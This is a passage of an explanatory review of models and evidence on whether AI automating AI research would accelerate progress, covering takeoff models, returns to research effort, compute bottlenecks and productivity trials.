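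All seven years of that saving come before AI can do every cognitive task, because takeoff ends there by definition. Some of them may come after AI can do all of AI research, since Davidson assumed that research on software and hardware would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Some of the saving also comes from AI making the economy richer, which increases spending on chips. Even so, the simulation is a clear example of substantial acceleration without full automation, though the effect is modest. By Amdahl's law, research would be 2.4 times as fast if AI did 58 percent of it instantly.

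The median of 2.9 years comes from running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. For software and hardware research alone, AI took a median of 4.3 years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent. This period is longer because it usually starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the work in the general economy, it may already do most of the work in AI research. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the general economy.

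Takeoff in this model can be short even without strong feedback. Most of the runs in which takeoff took less than a year combined a small gap with plenty of chips not yet in use for the largest training run. A company could then cross much of the gap just by buying or reassigning chips. In other runs, AI had already automated a lot of AI research before takeoff began.

Davidson expected progress to be fastest after takeoff as he defined it. He guessed that AI would go from doing all cognitive tasks to far surpassing people at them in less than a year, because companies could then put more than ten times as much effort into software research.

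His model leaves out data, assumes that abilities improve smoothly with research effort, and ignores delays between developing an AI and using it. Its 2023 assumption that algorithms double in efficiency about once a year is also dated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent estimate of one doubling every 4.5 months. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten takeoff if the rest of the model stayed the same, but the faster rate doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI.

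### Coding first, judgement later

Davidson's model measures automation as a single percentage. The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, separates the abilities that research requires and defines five milestones:

- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's programming.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of its AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than the best people.
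- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated coder arrives partway through Davidson's takeoff for research tasks, which ends with the superhuman AI researcher. His takeoff for the general economy ends a little before AI matches the top experts, because he compares AI with an ordinary professional.

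The gap between the first two milestones matters most for an early takeoff. An automated coder leaves people to choose experiments and judge what the results imply, a skill researchers call taste. In this model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how good its taste is. More programming allows more experiments only if there are chips to run them on, so the added benefit of an automated coder soon diminishes. Better taste makes every experiment more useful and needs no extra chips. The model therefore allows a moderate acceleration while people still supply the taste, and a much larger one once AI starts to supply it too.

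### How long each round of improvement takes

Many models of the feedback describe AI progress with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A simple model of AI speeding up AI research is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the capability or efficiency of AI, k is a constant, and p determines how strongly progress depends on the level already reached. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and explosive if p is above 1. When p is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the previous one, so A becomes infinite in the model after about 3.4 times the length of the first doubling.

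The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this equation makes infinite growth look too easy, because it assumes that each tiny improvement immediately starts producing others. In practice, someone has to train a new model or build a new chip before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Delays that short hardly matter, but each round of AI development can take months or years.

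Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and that each six-month round of research adds A² to it. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It doubles in the first round, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third, so growth is much faster than exponential. But capability is still finite after any number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount. The smooth equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after six months, when the stepped version has only doubled.

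Infinite growth therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time each round takes (the generation time) has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds are never completed. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Ord shows that even tiny, diminishing improvements lead to infinite growth if they add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough. Enormous improvements don't lead to it if the rounds shorten too slowly.

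His main example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who described it in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over all the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

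Solomonoff's example begins with full automation. Suppose instead that automation is partial, and that people keep a fixed share of the work in every doubling and never get faster. If they do 20 percent, their part always takes 0.4 years. The machines' part takes 1.6 years at first, then 0.8, then 0.4.

| Share of the work AI does | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 20 years |
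| 80% | 7.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 95% | 4.8 years | 1.0 year |
| All | 4.0 years | 1.4 days |

Ten doublings make computers about a thousand times faster. Whether AI does 95 percent of the work or all of it makes little difference to how long the first thousandfold gain takes. The second takes a year if AI does 95 percent of the work, and less than two days if it does all of it. Each generation takes at least as long as the human part of the work, which is the 1/(1 − a) limit in another form. As long as people keep any fixed share of the work, growth eventually settles at a fast but steady rate.

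Machines working alone would also need some minimum time to produce each generation of chips. For the eleventh doubling, Solomonoff's machines would have to design, build and install a new generation in 17 hours. If no generation could take less than three months, the first ten doublings would take 5.25 years instead of 4, and computers would then get 16 times faster every year. His example also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work, but keeping up the pace of chip improvement has required far more researchers and money over time.

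Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but that software is such a small part of the system that the gains would probably run out soon.

He therefore considers the following sequence plausible:

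1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the research, which shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. AI does everything, and progress is exponential again but much faster.
4. Progress slows as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

In this sequence, growth rates rise mainly during the second stage, while machines are replacing people. The usual view is that substantial acceleration begins once AI has taken over all the research. If AI could still shorten the generation time a lot after replacing people, much of the acceleration would come later.

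As Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed.

His analysis also limits what anyone could conclude from watching a takeoff begin. If an AI's measured ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the growth rate would be rising, but it could keep rising at that pace forever without becoming infinite, or stop rising as soon as the generation time reached its floor. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, since capability scores alone don't show how close that time is to its floor.

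### Acceleration in a few narrow skills

A may also stand for something much narrower than intelligence. Many models use computational efficiency, because researchers can measure it and because more efficient AI can do more research on the same chips. But an AI with unlimited computing power might still be worse than people at tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build this distinction into their models. They ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Suppose that algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. This affects the pace of further discoveries in two ways:

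- Existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier or harder to find.
- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster.

Progress accelerates if the two effects together raise the pace of discovery by more than 1 percent, and the growth rate falls if they raise it by less. This condition doesn't depend on full automation, so progress could accelerate while people still did some of the research, or slow down after they had stopped if new ideas became hard enough to find. A rough calibration in the paper suggests that the feedback was still too weak for progress to accelerate in 2026, though it was getting stronger.

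Amdahl's law shows why an acceleration that starts early might not last. Suppose that AI does 80 percent of the research and that its speed rises in proportion to the efficiency of its algorithms. While AI works at the same speed as people, a 1 percent gain in its speed makes research overall 0.8 percent faster. Once AI is four times as fast as people, the same gain adds only 0.5 percent, because the human work now takes up half the time. If existing knowledge contributes another 0.3 percent, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.8 percent. Acceleration would stop when the total reached 1 percent, with research only about 1.5 times as fast as before, unless AI took over more of the work.

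The condition includes only the skills useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call the skills that affect economic output broad capabilities. An AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while hardly improving at running a construction project or settling a legal dispute. AI progress would then take off by one measure while the AI was still well below human level in general, and economic growth might barely change.

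The narrow skills will probably improve first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a training method uses less power, so AI can try thousands of changes and learn from the results. Much other work has no such test, and improving at it may depend on data that a more efficient algorithm can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They expect it to include mathematics and software generally as well as AI research, so it would have some economic effect, but a very uneven one.

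Narrow progress could also spread to other kinds of work. An AI optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which other AI systems could then use to learn messy real-world jobs. Nobody knows how often such discoveries would occur, so a narrow acceleration could lead quickly to human-level AI or leave it almost as far away as before.

The acceleration would be harder to sustain if the economy gained little. A single company can use better AI to earn more revenue, buy more chips and improve its AI further, without any noticeable change in GDP. But if its AI improved only at improving itself, the company would eventually need outside customers or patient investors to pay for its computers.

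### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI will probably help with some problems more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

One cause is that a system may need two processes, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose that each uses half the compute needed for training. If AI makes the first process a hundred times more efficient, the total compute falls to 50.5% of the original amount, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement to the first process adds almost nothing. The arithmetic is the same as for partial automation, but here the bottleneck is an algorithm that AI can't improve rather than a job that only people can do.

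The other cause is that some kinds of improvement have a low limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

The improvements AI finds first may often be the first to run out. Ways to make a finished model cheaper to run are easy to test, but a better basic design is expensive to test because its advantage may show only in a large training run. A company could report several months of rapidly rising efficiency that came entirely from making finished models cheaper to run. This would look like the start of a takeoff, but progress would soon level off if AI couldn't also help find better designs.

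A spurt could still matter. If it made AI research several times faster for a year, society would have less time to prepare for the results. It could also make AI capable enough to start working on the remaining bottleneck, which would then lead to another spurt.

### Frictions in a software-driven takeoff

Chan and colleagues consider whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with the supply of chips roughly fixed. They conclude that one is possible, but that the evidence is preliminary and mixed. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have commercial interests in the answer.

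They start by calculating how many AI researchers existing chips could run. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current models. If the estimate is even roughly right, research labour would become far more plentiful once AI could do all of the work. Until then, the extra labour could speed up only the part of the work that AI could do.

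Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could keep this workforce from producing an explosion. The first is diminishing returns to research. Available estimates suggest that AI research could overcome this after full automation, but the margins of error are wide. A large workforce might also duplicate its own efforts, and some problems have to be solved one after another, so millions of researchers can't divide them up.

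The second friction is limited computing power and data. Researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-model results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues don't think the evidence settles whether small experiments will be enough.

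The supply of text from the internet is also growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. In AI research, it can similarly test a change and see whether training improves. In biology, it may have to wait for laboratory results, which are slower, more expensive and less certain. A shortage of data is therefore the friction most likely to produce a narrow acceleration.

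The third friction is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Automating other tasks fast enough could offset this in principle, as in the 2026 growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But how far AI research can accelerate before AI does all of it depends on which parts take longest to automate and how much they would slow the rest, and researchers have little data on either.

The last is that some processes take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if every improvement required a new model, there could be at most about four generations a year, however fast AI did everything else. Companies can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient algorithms could shorten the training needed to reach the same ability. There is no direct evidence on how much either method could shorten the wait.

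## Measured returns to AI research

Once AI does all of AI research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on the returns to research effort, r. Researchers estimate r from records of past progress. For AI, most central estimates are near or somewhat above 1, the threshold above which progress speeds up rather than slows down. While people still do part of the research, the pace also depends on how much each better AI system adds to the research, which is much harder to measure.

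### How researchers estimate r

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the quality of a technology. For AI, A is often the efficiency of its algorithms. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

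The simplest way to estimate r needs only two growth rates. If a technology improves at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so growing effort must exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production*, it follows that

r = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort

If a program's efficiency doubles every year while the research effort behind it doubles every two years, r is 2.

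The same equation shows what happens when AI supplies all the labour. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, so I is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues substitute this into Jones's equation and get

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p that Ord discusses, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when r is above 1. The two conditions are therefore the same, and Ord's objection about generation time applies to both.

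### Chips, chess and other records

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied roughly this method to several industries. It measured research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate took far more research labour over time.

Thorstad's figures for semiconductors come from this study. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r, the number of transistor doublings per doubling of research effort, was about 5. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use the same value for hardware.

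Bloom and his colleagues could study only industries where they could match a measure of progress to the research behind it. They gave up on the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on research into generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not add it all up. Measuring AI research poses the same difficulty, since AI draws on work in universities, other companies and neighbouring fields.

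Erdil and colleagues looked for better ways to estimate returns to research and tried them on software. One of their cases is Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. They measured how much the computing power it needed to play at a given strength fell between 2013 and 2024. The gains were uneven, with a large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. To account for such unevenness, Erdil and colleagues added random drift and sudden jumps to Jones's equation, then calculated which values of λ and β would make the record most likely.

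Erdil and colleagues still had to decide whose effort to count. For chess, it could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster in a young field because it starts small, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of r. The data could in principle show which measure is right, but they found that often no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Many of these records therefore contain little information about r, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

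The research group Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025):

| Software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought then lists two adjustments to r, raising it because more efficient training also makes more capable AI possible and lowering it because computing power for experiments is limited. One estimate that includes both is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought gives about even odds that software progress would accelerate by itself after full automation. It is more confident about chip design, where r is perhaps 4, but it puts the probability of acceleration there at only about 65 percent because chips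 may be approaching physical limits.

### Estimates for AI research

The most direct estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved in each subfield, and effort by the number of papers published each year. One advantage of counting papers rather than researchers is that it gives more weight to people who produce more.

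The central estimates of r for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in those could either accelerate or fade.

The language-model result is less reliable than it looks. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for language models, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Counting papers on language also misses research borrowed from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and work in computer vision heavily inspired that design. If the research that contributed to language models grew more slowly than the number of papers on language, the true r would be higher than the estimate.

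Growth in computing power creates an error in the other direction. Chan and colleagues note that algorithms and chips improved together, so some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have depended on larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains at high levels of computing power than at low ones. If so, r would be lower than the historical figure when the supply of chips is fixed.

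Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't count papers. They used OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025:

- Spending on computing power multiplied by about 3.7 a year.
- The number of staff multiplied by about 2.3 a year.
- Computing power accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of research.
- Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

When the two inputs are weighted by cost, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than algorithms improved, so r is about 0.96. Because this method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, the estimate could again be too low.

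All these values assume that research effort would grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. But if two-thirds of the effort comes from computing power for experiments, and that computing power is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only about 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective value of r by a factor of three. Their highest estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the others fall to lower values. The case for acceleration after full automation therefore depends less on the estimates of r than on whether AI researchers can manage without more experiments.

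### The tenfold projection

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They averaged the three subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. With these values, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

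The projection assumes that r is 1.4 and that nothing else slows progress. The same equations imply that software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down as quality approaches infinity, and that researchers have tested them only on growth of a few percent a year.

The date also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This would be surprising, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. The survey by Erdil and colleagues cites a review of past studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

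Limited computing power for experiments would change the result much more. Ho and Whitfill's correction puts r below 1, so each doubling would take about 46 percent longer than the one before, and progress would gradually slow. Progress might still be very fast at first. The projection starts from today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research might suddenly have the equivalent of millions of researchers.

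### While people still do part of the research

These estimates describe the period after full automation because they assume that research effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of AI, which is true only if AI does all the work. If AI does a share f of software research, progress accelerates only if f × r is above 1, according to the growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. AI would have to do 53 percent of the research if r is 1.9, and 83 percent if r is 1.2. Bottlenecks would raise both figures.

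*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. In its model, a 1 percent improvement in AI lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Past values of r contain no information about the second effect because they are based on progress made by people. The model leaves out computing power for experiments.

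Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback under partial automation. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

1. The returns to research effort. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, and research effort also roughly tripled, so r is about 1.
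2. The effect of efficiency on capability. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In the formula this quantity is 6.5.
3. The effect of capability on research. This is the percentage by which one extra ECI point raises research productivity.

The third quantity is unknown, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to sustain itself. Suppose a new model is one point better than the last and makes research 15 percent more productive. With r at 1, algorithms eventually become 15 percent more efficient, which adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5), so each point leads to another. Below 15 percent, each round adds less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7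 did.

To see whether AI was near this threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1.

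In the nuclear pile analogy, k is 0.6, so an improvement from outside the loop, such as a larger training run, would eventually lead to about 2.5 times as much progress as it would without feedback. Feedback of this size matters, but it would die out if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

All three inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, since it rests on staff's reports about themselves. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points came from a different model. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, because human work is only part of research effort. If its share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill's cost shares suggest, making engineers four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold.

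The value of r is uncertain in the other direction. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and a 2026 estimate that includes more kinds of software progress puts the improvement at tenfold. Changing one input at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.6 |
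| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 1.2 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 0.3 |
| Engineers' work is one-third of research effort | 15% | 0.2 |

The second row probably overstates r, which it puts above the threshold, because it combines a recent estimate of progress with a figure for growth in effort that omits research done by AI. AI was doing much more research by 2026. The last two rows correct errors that almost certainly exist to some degree. I​n all, r was probably below 0.6 over this period, though the published inputs also allow a value above 1.

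Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect of efficiency on capability as the best measured of the three. They estimated it from how models' ECI scores relate to the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms and more computing power have the same effect. This assumption may be wrong if many new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Progress on a fixed supply of chips would then add fewer ECI points than the historical figure implies.

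They think the feedback loop is getting stronger because a given improvement seems to help research more as AI becomes more capable. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use in a laboratory. An average over 16 points can hide this. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the last 8 would have added 19 percent, which is already above the threshold. The average therefore doesn't show that the feedback was still too weak at the end of the period. Finding out would require repeated measurements across successive models.

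### Whether labour can replace experiments

The largest correction to r comes from the computing power needed for experiments. Its size depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A large team might design its experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them, or it might have many good ideas and no chips to test them on.

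*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how well computing power substitutes for researchers at leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies respond to such a change by increasing computing power per employee, the better the two inputs substitute for each other.

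They fitted two models and got opposite answers. The first uses labour and total research computing power as inputs and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power. The second replaces total computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

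Whether software alone can drive a takeoff depends on this elasticity. If it is above 1, the condition for explosive growth after full automation is the usual r > 1. If it is exactly 1, the correction for computing power applies. If it is below 1, no number of AI researchers can produce explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips, unless past discoveries make new ones so much easier that a human team of constant size would eventually have caused an explosion anyway, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

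The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of what the company used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 percent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs used 10 percent. The error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was. The assumption is especially a problem for the second model because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It is hard to estimate the effect of experiments from data in which their number is constant.

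The first result is also less secure than it appears. The estimate stayed above 1 when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only the years since 2020, or used only DeepMind, whose wage data are the best. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar even though it is below the threshold of 1.

Even an elasticity below 1 could allow a substantial acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier two-task example, progress would be at most twice as fast. Finding that the elasticity is below 1 would therefore rule out an infinite explosion but leave open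 anything from a barely noticeable speed-up to decades of progress in a single year.

Some evidence favours the more pessimistic model. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes work by a research group at the University of Chicago and reports that the algorithmic improvements that add most to the abilities of large models take the most computing power to find and test. This is the expected result if experiments have to grow along with the models.

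Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to predict large-scale results from small experiments as fixed. If AI kept improving that ability, the same chips could support more and more useful experiments. To measure directly how computing power affects research, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could run the largest of these tests.

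### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With the λ of 1.40 in the tenfold projection, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The economist Philip Trammell, now at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. Adding a second factory that makes the same product can double the supply, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

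Some of the work also has to happen in sequence. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. AI research has similar delays. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each training run is partly a chain of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before.

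Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort is limited by either the supply of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer. If r is above 1 and AI takes over all the research, there are three possibilities:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, growth is explosive, as in the standard model.
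- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than AI itself, growth is explosive but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, progress may become much faster but does not keep accelerating.

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. This weakens the conclusion that Chan and colleagues and others draw from the historical estimates. Those estimates come from a time when researchers were scarce, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if researchers became almost unlimited.

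AI researchers would probably be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number that can work together, but a one-time increase would not keep up with a workforce that kept growing. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a much smaller group of people who think differently. Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually by training the copies to differ.

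Nobody has yet measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making a small language model faster to train. Researchers could then measure the group size at which extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

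## Experiments that set AI to do AI research

Since 2025, researchers have run many controlled experiments to test which parts of AI research can already be done by AI systems that still fall short of people in other ways. The systems did best when a computer could quickly score each attempt, and much worse when they had to judge what was worth pursuing.

### Programmers with and without AI tools

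One of the most careful early tests found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

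Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The projects were large, with strict standards, and the programmers knew the code extremely well, so AI helped them less than it would have helped a newcomer. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers faster.

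Anthropic's staff may have overstated their fourfold gain from AI, and the programmers' mistaken impressions suggest by how much. The programmers in the trial thought their tasks took 80 percent of the usual time, but the tasks actually took 119 percent, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their gain would be about 2.7-fold, and the feedback strength that Cunningham and colleagues based on it would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4.

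METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The second trial probably understates how much AI helped. Many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

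Both trials measured only programming, which is one part of AI research. Participants had to satisfy a human reviewer, not just pass an automatic test.

### Making training code faster

AI has improved much faster at a programming task with an exact score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, and it has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

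In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. It doesn't report how many people this estimate is based on, or how much faster a researcher could make the code in a week.

The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models is more informative, because they all started with the same task.

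Even a real 52-fold speed-up might add little to the pace of research. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and that training code is running for 10 of them, while the other 90 go on work that the faster code doesn't affect:

- A 3-fold speed-up cuts the 10 days to 3.3. The project takes 93.3 days, so research is about 7 percent faster.
- A 52-fold speed-up cuts them to 0.2. The project takes 90.2 days, so research is about 11 percent faster.

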